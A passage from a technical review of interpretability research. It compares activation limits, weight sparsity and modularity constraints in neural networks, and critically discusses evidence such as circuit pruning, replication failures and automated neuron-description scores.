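| No limit, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
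| No limit, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| No limit, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Extra width seems to help a little. At equal width, the limit more than doubles the margin over guessing, from 0.167 to 0.366.

The test sampled active examples in proportion to firing strength, so weak firings again counted for less. Korznikov and colleagues also published examples at several strengths for 20 neurons. One neuron fires on phrases such as "learned a lesson", and even its weak firings are on text about lessons. Another fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At about a tenth of that strength, it fires on ordinary words such as "that", "it" and "in". A hard limit therefore doesn't ensure that a neuron's description fits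 its weak firings.

The team also looked for circuits made of feed-forward neurons, leaving attention intact. They switched off every feed-forward neuron outside a candidate circuit and measured how much of the correct next word's probability remained. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons are enough to keep 95% of it. Some of these neurons respond to single words such as "something", some respond to the character's hunger, and some raise the probability of "eat" directly. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer kept at least 95% of the probability, and the median circuit for those 15 had 12 neurons.

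A small circuit can be sufficient to produce an answer without being necessary for it. For the prompt that should end in "mirror", three neurons alone kept 96% of the probability, but switching off just those three still left about 90%. The circuits are also small partly because the architecture lets at most 40 feed-forward neurons fire on any one token across the five layers. The paper reports no circuit sizes for models without this limit, so it is hard to tell how much smaller the limit makes the circuits.

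### What the limit costs

Across the 35 models, the loss on held-out stories roughly follows

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Lowering K from 64 to 8 multiplies the predicted loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this increase, the width must grow by a factor r for which r^0.038 = 8^0.015. Solving for r gives

r = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 8^0.395 ≈ 2.3

so a block with 1,000 neurons would need about 2,300. The exponents are uncertain, and taking the extremes of their 95% intervals gives factors from about 1.9 to 3.0.

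Removing the limit altogether reduces the required width much more. The unlimited model that matches the main sparse model's loss has 1,024 neurons per block, an eighth as many. Extra width also requires more computation even when most neurons stay off, because the block must calculate every activation before it can find the largest K. Korznikov and colleagues are optimistic about this because mixtures of experts already expand their effective width by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation.

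Very wide blocks also leave many neurons almost unused. At K = 8, 3.5% of neurons almost never fire when M = 32, and 22.9% almost never fire when M = 64, even though the training procedure regularly restarted inactive ones. All 35 models were trained with the same random seed on the same simple dataset, so the fitted exponents may not carry over to larger models or harder text.

### Using the sparse model as an answer key

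Methods that search a model for features are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. In the Sparse Transformer, each block's output is by construction a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one of the middle blocks. The autoencoder reconstructs the block's output from that same output. The transcoder has a similar structure but predicts the output from the block's input, so it has to imitate the block's computation. Both had 8,192 features with eight active, matching the block.

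For each true neuron, the researchers found the learned feature whose output vector pointed in the most similar direction. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder, so neither method recovered the neurons exactly. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would usually score about 0.24.

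The sparse autoencoder could have represented the true vectors perfectly, but it found different vectors that also rebuild the output well, with a reconstruction error of about 4%. The transcoder's error was about 1%. The transcoder had an advantage because it has the same form as the block it imitates, but it still scored higher when the forms differed. For example, with four active features instead of eight, it scored 0.661 and the autoencoder scored 0.378.

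To test superposition, the researchers trained an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same sparse block. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity of a typical neuron in this smaller copy. One neuron responded to body parts, verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". Compressing readable neurons can therefore produce polysemantic ones. The experiment does not show whether ordinary language models are compressed versions of wider sparse models, because the copy learned only to imitate a block that was already sparse.

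### Photographs and web text

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Similarity is measured by cosine, which doesn't change if all the vectors are rotated together, so no single entry needs to have a meaning. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) changed this by applying ReLU to the final vector and lengthening it from 768 entries to 55,296. It used neither a sparsity penalty nor a TopK rule. After training on 2.2 billion image–text pairs, one version had 0.66% of its entries active, or about 365, and a sparser version had 0.47%.

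Accuracy on image classification barely changed. Averaged over six tests, it was 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP, 75.6% for the first version and 75.1% for the second. Success at finding the right image for a caption fell from 45.5% for the ordinary CLIP to 43.7% for the first version and 41.8% for the second. In smaller trials, an L1 penalty and a TopK rule both gave less accurate models than ReLU. They turned off most entries from the start of training, whereas ReLU did so gradually, and Qin and colleagues think the early restriction limited what the network could learn.

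The readability score, called Clarity, is high when the images that activate an entry resemble one another according to a separate CLIP model. On the ImageNet photographs, the sparser version scored 0.559 and two sets of sparse autoencoders scored about 0.52, while the baseline for the whole dataset was 0.485. Both sets of autoencoders were trained on different, existing CLIP models, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. A high Clarity score doesn't mean a person could name what the images share.

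Many entries in the final vector seem easy to name, because the words and images that activate each one match. During training, one entry responded first to "goatee", then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham. However, the constraint applies only to the final vector, so it doesn't directly make the layers that compute it easier to interpret.

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 20 billion tokens of web text. After every layer except the last two, they kept only 64 of the residual stream's 1,024 or 2,048 entries. The largest model had 24 layers and, judging by its dimensions, about a billion parameters. Introducing the limit gradually over the first fifth of training improved the results.

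The limit made these models considerably worse. In the largest model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The paper nevertheless describes the accuracies as competitive.

Its main evidence for readability is token entropy, which is low when an entry responds to a narrow range of tokens. The limit lowered this entropy from around 8 or 9 in most layers to between 6 and 7. But sparsity alone can produce entropy that low, even if the tokens an entry responds to are unrelated. With 64 of 2,048 entries active, each entry is on about 3% of the time on average. An entry that responded equally to a random 3% of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would respond to about 1,000 of them, and its entropy would be ln(1,000), or about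 6.9.

A second measure, semantic entropy, has a different weakness. It is low when an entry's tokens are all about equally similar to one another, whether they are all related or all unrelated.

Takahashi and colleagues also show that raising a single entry can change the generated text. Raising one that responds to "work" turned the opening "Once upon a time" into a passage about a power plant and its engine. Raising one for numbers produced mostly number words. Some entries therefore affect the output roughly as expected, but they chose entries that already looked selective, so we can't tell from these examples how many others would behave as well.

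### Models made sparse for speed

Engineers also want sparse activations because computers can skip calculations that involve zeros, and some large models have become sparse as a result. *BitSparse* (2026) measured two models that use squared ReLU activations. In a 162-million-parameter model, zeros made up about half of the feed-forward activations early in training and 82% later. In Nemotron-H-8B, a finished model with 8 billion parameters, the figure was 92.7%.

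An L1 penalty on feed-forward activations can reduce the number of active neurons much further. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters with this penalty. Without it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU had an average of 911 active neurons out of 5,632 in each block. A mild penalty reduced the average to below 30 and mean accuracy on seven tasks from 46.4% to 46.2%. The number of active neurons fell with model size, from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest.

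Rescaling a block's linear branch can lower this penalty without changing the model's outputs, although weight decay discourages it. The number of active neurons is therefore better evidence of sparsity than the penalty's value. That number also fell sharply, so training clearly did more than shrink the activations.

Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, used sparse weights and activations to speed up training by 1.4 to 1.7 times without reducing quality, and finished with ordinary dense training. Some current models lack activations that are exactly zero, and Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that methods relying on such zeros do not apply directly to modern language models. They also find that the potential for activation sparsity grows with model size.

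Cetin and colleagues found that pieces of web addresses activate few neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activate many. This shows where the model does most of its computation, but not what any single neuron responds to or whether a person could interpret it. In the Sparse Transformer experiments, models with ReLU and no TopK limit scored only 0.565 to 0.667 on the automated interpretability test, so having some inactive neurons is evidently not enough. The penalised models are far sparser than ordinary ReLU models, and the same test would be an easy way to find out whether their neurons are more interpretable.

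Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, studied both efficiency and readability, but in models of very different sizes. His feed-forward layers have several parallel channels, each of which selects eight neurons at a time from a large pool. These layers performed competitively in language models of up to 4 billion parameters. To study readability, he used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories and compared which neurons it used on different words. The set for "dog" resembled the sets for "cat", "bunny" and "mouse", but the nearest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection with it. This suggests that groups of neurons can have a recognisable role, at least in a small model.

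### The largest models with evidence of readability

The largest model with a clear reported gain in readability is a SoLU model with 12 billion parameters. Elhage and colleagues describe the gain as very strong, but they used a soft constraint and based the ratings only on strong firings. They did not run a blinded test on weak firings, where the normalisation layer would let hidden features through.

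The best evidence about hard limits on active neurons comes from the five-layer Sparse Transformer, whose feed-forward blocks have about 21 million weights in total. The billion-parameter models of Takahashi and colleagues are much larger, but nobody has run an automated or blinded human test of whether descriptions of their neurons predict new firings.

The Sparse Transformer also lacks an important null baseline, an untrained model with the same TopK rule. Even with random weights, a neuron in the first layer might fire on only a handful of words, and GPT-4o-mini could describe those accurately. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 0.866 score comes from what the model learned and how much from having only eight active neurons.

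## Training experiments that set most weights to zero

Limiting the number of active neurons does not reduce the number of connections between them. In the main Sparse Transformer, each neuron can still read from all 256 entries of the residual stream, so a person who knows what a neuron responds to must examine 256 weights to find out why. Weight sparsity removes most of these connections. Rescaling cannot restore them, so the number of remaining connections means the same thing in a deep network as in a shallow one.

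### Sparse final layers

A deep classifier usually ends in a linear layer, which scores each class by adding up weighted features. If the layers below stay fixed, fitting this layer is an ordinary sparse regression, and a zero weight means the same thing as in the lasso. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) simplified an image classifier this way. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They standardised the network's 2,048 final features and refitted the last layer with an elastic net, which combines an L1 penalty with a squared L2 penalty. About 20 features per class were enough for good accuracy.

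Some of a dense layer's accuracy depends on many small weights, so its largest weights explain its predictions poorly. The table shows each layer's accuracy with all its features, with only the ten that have the largest weights for each class, and with all but those ten.

| Final layer | All features | Top ten only | Without the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

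The contrast was sharper for a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When each layer used only its top five features, the dense layer scored 53.1%, close to guessing, and the sparse layer scored 90.4%.

Wong and colleagues also asked online workers to predict the image classifier's choices. Each worker saw pictures representing five features that the layer uses for an unnamed class, with their weights, and picked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one; guessing would give 33%. The sparse layers also helped find faults. Developers had trained one comment filter to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of abuse, and Wong and colleagues found from its sparse layer that it now treated them as signs of harmlessness. Adding the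 word "christianity" to a rude comment lowered its toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.49, below the threshold for flagging it.

However, the features are as hard to interpret as before. Wong and colleagues described them with LIME, which highlights the parts of an input that matter, and with synthetic images that strongly activate a feature. These images were often hard to make sense of, so the main examples come from a network trained to resist small changes to its input.

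If training can change the features, a sparse last layer also fails the any-model test. Any classifier can use its class scores as features, so its last layer needs only one weight per class, however tangled the layers below are. Wong and colleagues avoid this by freezing the features before fitting the last layer. A constraint meant to make the whole network readable has to apply to every layer.

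### Training a transformer with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied such a constraint at OpenAI. Most of their models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and learn to predict Python code that larger language models wrote. Training works as follows:

1. Start with a dense network and take an ordinary training step.
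2. In every weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. Repeat, lowering that fraction steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.
4. Hold the fraction there for the rest of training.

Suppose a row has four weights and keeps only the two largest in magnitude, setting the others to zero. After one training step, (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, 0.02) becomes (0.8, −0.3, 0, 0). If the next step changes the row to (0.79, −0.03, 0.06, −0.01), it becomes (0.79, 0, 0.06, 0). The third weight has replaced the second, which is possible because training still computes a gradient for every weight, including those at zero.

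The rule that sets most weights to zero is a hard constraint. Gao and colleagues compared it with a penalty that approximates L0 and found that the penalty gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often drove all the weights to zero, and the model stopped learning.

A milder limit applies to activations. The model keeps only the quarter with the largest absolute values at each point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream, and also inside the blocks. Some activation sparsity helped, but too strict a limit worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size. One part of the model stays dense, a table of about 4.2 million numbers with an entry for every pair of tokens. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

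### Circuits for Python tasks

To measure how readable these models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set or "+=" if it holds a string.

For each task, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss of 0.15, which a model would reach by always giving the correct answer a probability of 86%. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or one entry of the residual stream as a block reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning procedure gives each node an on–off switch and trains the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left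 on, while the weights stay fixed. A node that is off is held at its average activation over the training text.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model. Part of this gap comes from how edges are counted. Ten neurons that each take input from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but may have only a few in a sparse one. Fewer edges still leave less to inspect, but the 16-fold gap doesn't show that the sparse model uses fewer parts.

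The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head looks back from the end of the string. Attention copies a value from earlier tokens, mostly from those whose key matches the current token's query. The first neuron supplies the key, so the head finds the opening mark. The second supplies the value, so the head copies a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one, which decides the closing mark.

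The query is nearly constant. Replacing it with a fixed number throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, 32 of which are not used in this task. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel marks opening brackets, an attention head averages that mark over all the preceding tokens, and a second head turns the average into a yes or no. The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. Two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 100 average 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and the full, unpruned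 model did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list error too.

These predictions are stronger evidence than a small circuit, because they test the account on inputs that played no part in building it. But the drawing of the bracket circuit is less complete than that of the quotation circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 59 other neurons and channels with 1,217 more edges. The researchers removed these and other redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, which they chose because they looked simple.

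### Width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights between about 0.9 million and 14.8 million. In a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, a summary for general readers, presents this as a way to get more capable models with simpler circuits.

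For a fixed number of nonzero weights, a wider model has more positions where they can go. Making the model ten times larger adds about log₂(10), or 3.3, bits of choice about where to put each nonzero weight. It also leaves fewer nonzero weights for each neuron and channel.

More training data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also tested readability by replacing each node's activation with one of two fixed values, to see whether "on" and "off" were enough to explain what it did. Wider models tended to do better on this test, but models with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse, so sparsity looked less useful here than when judged by circuit size. The results were noisy, and some nodes clearly need more than two values. The bracket counter, for example, distinguishes between text outside a list, text one level deep and text two levels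 deep.

Gao and colleagues found it challenging to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and making the models wider has not yet removed this limit. Even GPT-2 small, a dense model, has about 85 million weights in its transformer blocks. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still states the limit, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, repeats it.

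### Why the models are so expensive

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers fastest, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other circuits together perform about 60 trillion.

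Training also computes gradients for all the weights, most of which are zero, to decide which connections should return, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. A wider model therefore needs more compute and memory to train even if its number of nonzero weights stays the same. Discarding most of the running averages saved memory but noticeably harmed training. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce the overhead, but argue that multiplication with irregularly sparse weights can never be as efficient as dense multiplication, even on specialised hardware.

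In a forum post announcing the work, leogao (2025), the paper's first author, called it unlikely that anyone will ever train frontier models this way. He aims to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If the compute ratio held at that size, such a model would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3.

### Bridges to dense models

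Sparse models could also help to explain dense ones if the two worked alike. A little evidence suggests that they do. Sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between dense models trained from different random seeds. But two models can predict the same tokens poorly for different reasons.

Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models to follow an existing dense model layer by layer. Before each attention or feed-forward block, a bridge translates between the two residual streams. Its encoder turns dense activations into sparse ones with a linear map followed by the rule that keeps only the largest activations, and its decoder is a linear map in the other direction. The training loss has three terms besides ordinary prediction:

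- Each translation should match the other model's actual activations.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes, the output should match that of the dense model.
- The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

They tested the bridges on two tasks, using one four-layer dense model and a separate sparse model for each task. In the first task, they took a sparse channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, changed its activation on a double-quoted string to its value on a single-quoted one, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second task, changing a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

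This shows that a direction in the dense model affects the right answer, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Training also adjusted both the bridges and the sparse model to make the hybrids work. A bridge could therefore supply some of the structure itself, as a flexible alignment map can, so a dense model with random weights would be a useful baseline.

### When a small circuit is misleading

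Pruning searches for any set of nodes that gives the right answers while the rest of the network stays frozen. A network with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ possible sets of 30 nodes, so the search may find one that performs the task in a way the full network never does.

In February 2026, another researcher repeated the study on short English stories and tested the circuits for this, measuring a circuit's size by its number of nodes. In two of the three tasks, which involved choosing between pronouns, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. The dense model's extra edges cannot explain that result. In the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

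Four further results cast doubt on the circuits themselves.

First, pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task that the model would not be expected to perform. The researcher changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough to give these answers with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough to be mistaken for an explanation.

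Second, a circuit could leave out an important step. In one full model, an attention head attends to the person's name to choose the pronoun. Pruning removed the queries and keys it needs to do this, so in the circuit the head gave every token equal attention. The circuit still worked because the remaining values were large only on names.

Third, nodes changed roles. One node was negative on female names in a pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning, so it could not have been helping the full model distinguish them.

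Fourth, many circuits failed on inputs that the full model handled. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Kim urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. The full model gave the correct pronoun 89% of the time for man-woman pairs and 81% for pairs of the same gender. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender.

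Normalisation helps explain how so few nodes can be enough. Suppose the full model writes 5 in the direction of the correct answer and the residual stream has length 50. After division by the length, the answer's share is 0.1. If a circuit writes only 0.5 in that direction but pruning shrinks the stream to length 1, the share is 0.5, so the answer is stronger even though the circuit writes a tenth as much towards it. When the researcher fixed the normaliser's divisor at its value in the full model, circuits became much larger but not reliably more faithful. Circuits from the larger model then generalised better to pairs of the same gender, but those from the smaller model generalised worse.

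### What survives the replication

Gao and colleagues argued that freezing nodes at their averages was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance more often than they help. They also checked that removing the circuit from an intact model badly damaged its performance. In the nonsense task, however, unusual activations clearly helped. The replication mostly set unwanted nodes to zero rather than to their averages, though, because zeros gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, even though matching a pronoun to a name would then have taken about 100 nodes.

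The replication shows that a pruned circuit can be small and have a low task loss without showing how the model works. This doesn't undermine the training constraint, which sets weights to zero before anyone prunes the model. Some of the evidence about individual circuits also holds. Gao and colleagues confirmed the bracket circuit's predicted failures in the unpruned model, so pruning could not have produced them. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size came from the same pruning procedure and needs to be remeasured with a more reliable one.

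A proposed remedy is to remove random subsets of the nodes outside a circuit, instead of always removing all of them, because a faithful circuit should give the same answer whichever outside nodes are present. Suppose node A adds 3 to the score of "is" and node B subtracts 3, so they cancel in the full model. Ordinary pruning can keep A and delete B, leaving a circuit that outputs "is" with high confidence. Under random ablation, B stays active in about half of the tests and cancels A again, so the false circuit fails.

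A stricter version lets an adversary choose which nodes to remove. Without limits, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting small amounts of noise in individual inputs. One solution is to make it remove the same nodes for every input in a batch. Parameter decomposition methods, which split trained weights into components, already use both random and adversarial ablations in training.

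### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the pruning problem is to leave the network whole and remove a single weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can describe when a weight matters across all the text a model learned from. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the tokens at which the model's predictions change most.
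2. Give a language model those tokens with up to eight tokens of context on each side, and have it write 100 candidate rules as short Python functions.
3. Score each rule by restoring the weight only at the tokens where the rule says it matters, and then only at all the other tokens.

Let Δ be the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere. The scores are

recovery = 1 − (remaining increase when the weight is restored where the rule holds) / Δ

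inverse = 1 − (remaining increase when the weight is restored everywhere else) / Δ

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

If restoring the weight where the rule holds leaves 10% of the increase, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 95%, inverse is 0.05, and the score is 0.9. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and hold for at most half of all tokens, which excludes rules such as "always". A random rule that covers 40% of tokens would score about 0.4, so a rule should rarely pass by chance.

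In Gao and colleagues' Python model, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from", and restoring it only there recovers its whole effect. Another weight belongs to a neuron that detects quotation marks. Rules based only on the current token failed to explain that weight (the best scored −0.98) because the same mark can open or close a string. Including a few previous tokens in the rule raised the score to 0.83.

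Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the Python model, one sparse and one dense model from the February replication, and Pythia-70m, which is a small dense model trained on varied text. They sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers and rescored each rule on text that was not used to write it. In the last column, a weight counts only if its average score over ten new samples passes and is reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

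| Model | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 listing, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the less strict column. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, and the sparse one's rate is about six times higher.

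Dense models may be at a disadvantage because each weight's effect is so small that it is hard to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report the same ordering among weights with effects of similar size, so small effects probably don't explain the whole gap. The ordering also held when they used other language models to write the rules, although the pass rates changed by up to 30 percentage points.

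The conclusion that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation counts zero weights as explained. In the Python model, about 99% of weights are zero, so explaining 15% of the rest adds only about 0.15 percentage points. The other 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. However, some of the unexplained weights may have simple roles that a test on nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person.

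The examples show that a neuron's name can leave out much of what the neuron does. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Some of these raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", or respond to commas and full stops. Some of these rules scored too low to pass on their own, and the other 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

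### Adding sparse connections after training

Starting from an existing dense model takes less compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zero. This creates a set of intermediate units, each of which connects some of the inputs to some of the outputs. For example, a layer that adds up four inputs and sends the total to four outputs has 16 weights, but a single intermediate unit can do the same with eight connections, four incoming and four outgoing.

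The most direct comparison with sparse training used GPT-2 small. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in its blocks, leaving 26.77 million nonzero weights, then adjusted the values of those weights without adding connections. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens of fitting and adjustment. A model of the same shape that they trained from scratch with the method of Gao and colleagues had a loss of 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens. The new method used about 0.7% as many tokens, but that figure excludes the data OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

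Circuits from the two models were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit hardly lowered its performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary for the tasks. This failure is weak evidence against sparse training. About 32% of the model's weights were nonzero, compared with about 0.1% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and it had no limit on activations. Removing a circuit would also make little difference if the model could barely do the task with the circuit intact.

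Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. Circuits in that matrix needed fewer connections than a transcoder's circuits to have the same effect on the task. To show that people can understand the units, they examined six from a GPT-2 circuit for comparing numbers. Judging by the 20 places where each unit was most active in a short sample of text, four responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. They warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning.

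## Training experiments that divide a network into modules

Weight sparsity limits how many connections a network has, but not which neurons they join, so a network can lose 99% of its weights and still have no natural place to divide it. In a modular network, the connections fall into separate groups. Researchers have tried to produce such groups by penalising certain connections, by controlling which training data can change which neurons, and by building separate sub-networks into the architecture.

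### Modularity as a property of the wiring

Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is a line whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. The volume of a group is the total strength of the connections at each of its neurons, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once at each end. For groups X₁ to Xₖ, the normalised cut is

n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of the connections that leave Xᵢ) / (volume of Xᵢ)

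If two groups each have a volume of 10 and one connection of strength 1 joins them, the normalised cut is 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. Doubling every weight in the network gives 2/20 + 2/20, which is still 0.2. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, points out that the score therefore doesn't change if training only scales all the weights by the same factor.

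Rescaling a single neuron does change the score. Suppose the connection between the groups is the only outgoing weight of a ReLU neuron in the first group, and that neuron's incoming weights all come from inside the group and add up to 1. Multiplying its incoming weights and offset by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 leaves the network's outputs the same. But the strength of the connection between the groups drops to 0.25 and the volumes become 15.25 and 9.25, so the normalised cut falls to about 0.04. The score therefore fails the equal-output test unless something fixes each neuron's scale.

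Finding the best division is impractical, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called spectral clustering to divide the network into twelve groups. Dividing the score by twelve gives the average share of a group's volume that comes from connections leaving the group. A random split into twelve equal groups would give a share of about 11/12 and a score of about 11.

### What trained networks score

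The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits. After normal training, a second phase pruned 90% of the weights by gradually setting the smallest to zero. Before training, such networks score between 10.2 and 10.4. The table compares trained networks with copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer. Dropout means switching off random neurons during training.

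| Network | Score | Average of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Noise it could not learn, pruned | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Noise it memorised, pruned | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

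Training and pruning together lowered the score from about 10.3 to 8.88, but the shuffled copies average 9.18, so roughly four fifths of the drop comes from having few nonzero weights of uneven size, regardless of their position. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights, which keeps the connections but changes their strengths. These copies scored lower than the fully shuffled ones but higher than the trained networks, so both the pattern of connections and their strengths contribute to the grouping. Even with dropout, about 70% of a typical group's volume comes from connections that leave the group, and in the 2020 version Filan and colleagues describe their trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

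The noise experiments used images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks never did better than guessing, and their connections were no more grouped than the shuffled ones. With 3,000 images and a longer training run, they memorised every label, and their connections became about as grouped as those of the digit networks. Grouping therefore accompanies learning, and training steps alone do not produce it. But random labels on random pixels have no subtasks that a person could name. Since a network can reach a score of 8.75 without such subtasks, a similar score on digits is not evidence that the digit network's groups do recognisable jobs.

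The L1 row shows that sparsity can even work against grouping, since these networks scored far worse than their own shuffled copies. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty had misleadingly good scores near zero because a few small groups had become disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained them until this stopped happening. Fixing the number of groups at twelve doesn't fully solve the any-model problem, because a tangled network with eleven small disconnected groups would still score almost perfectly.

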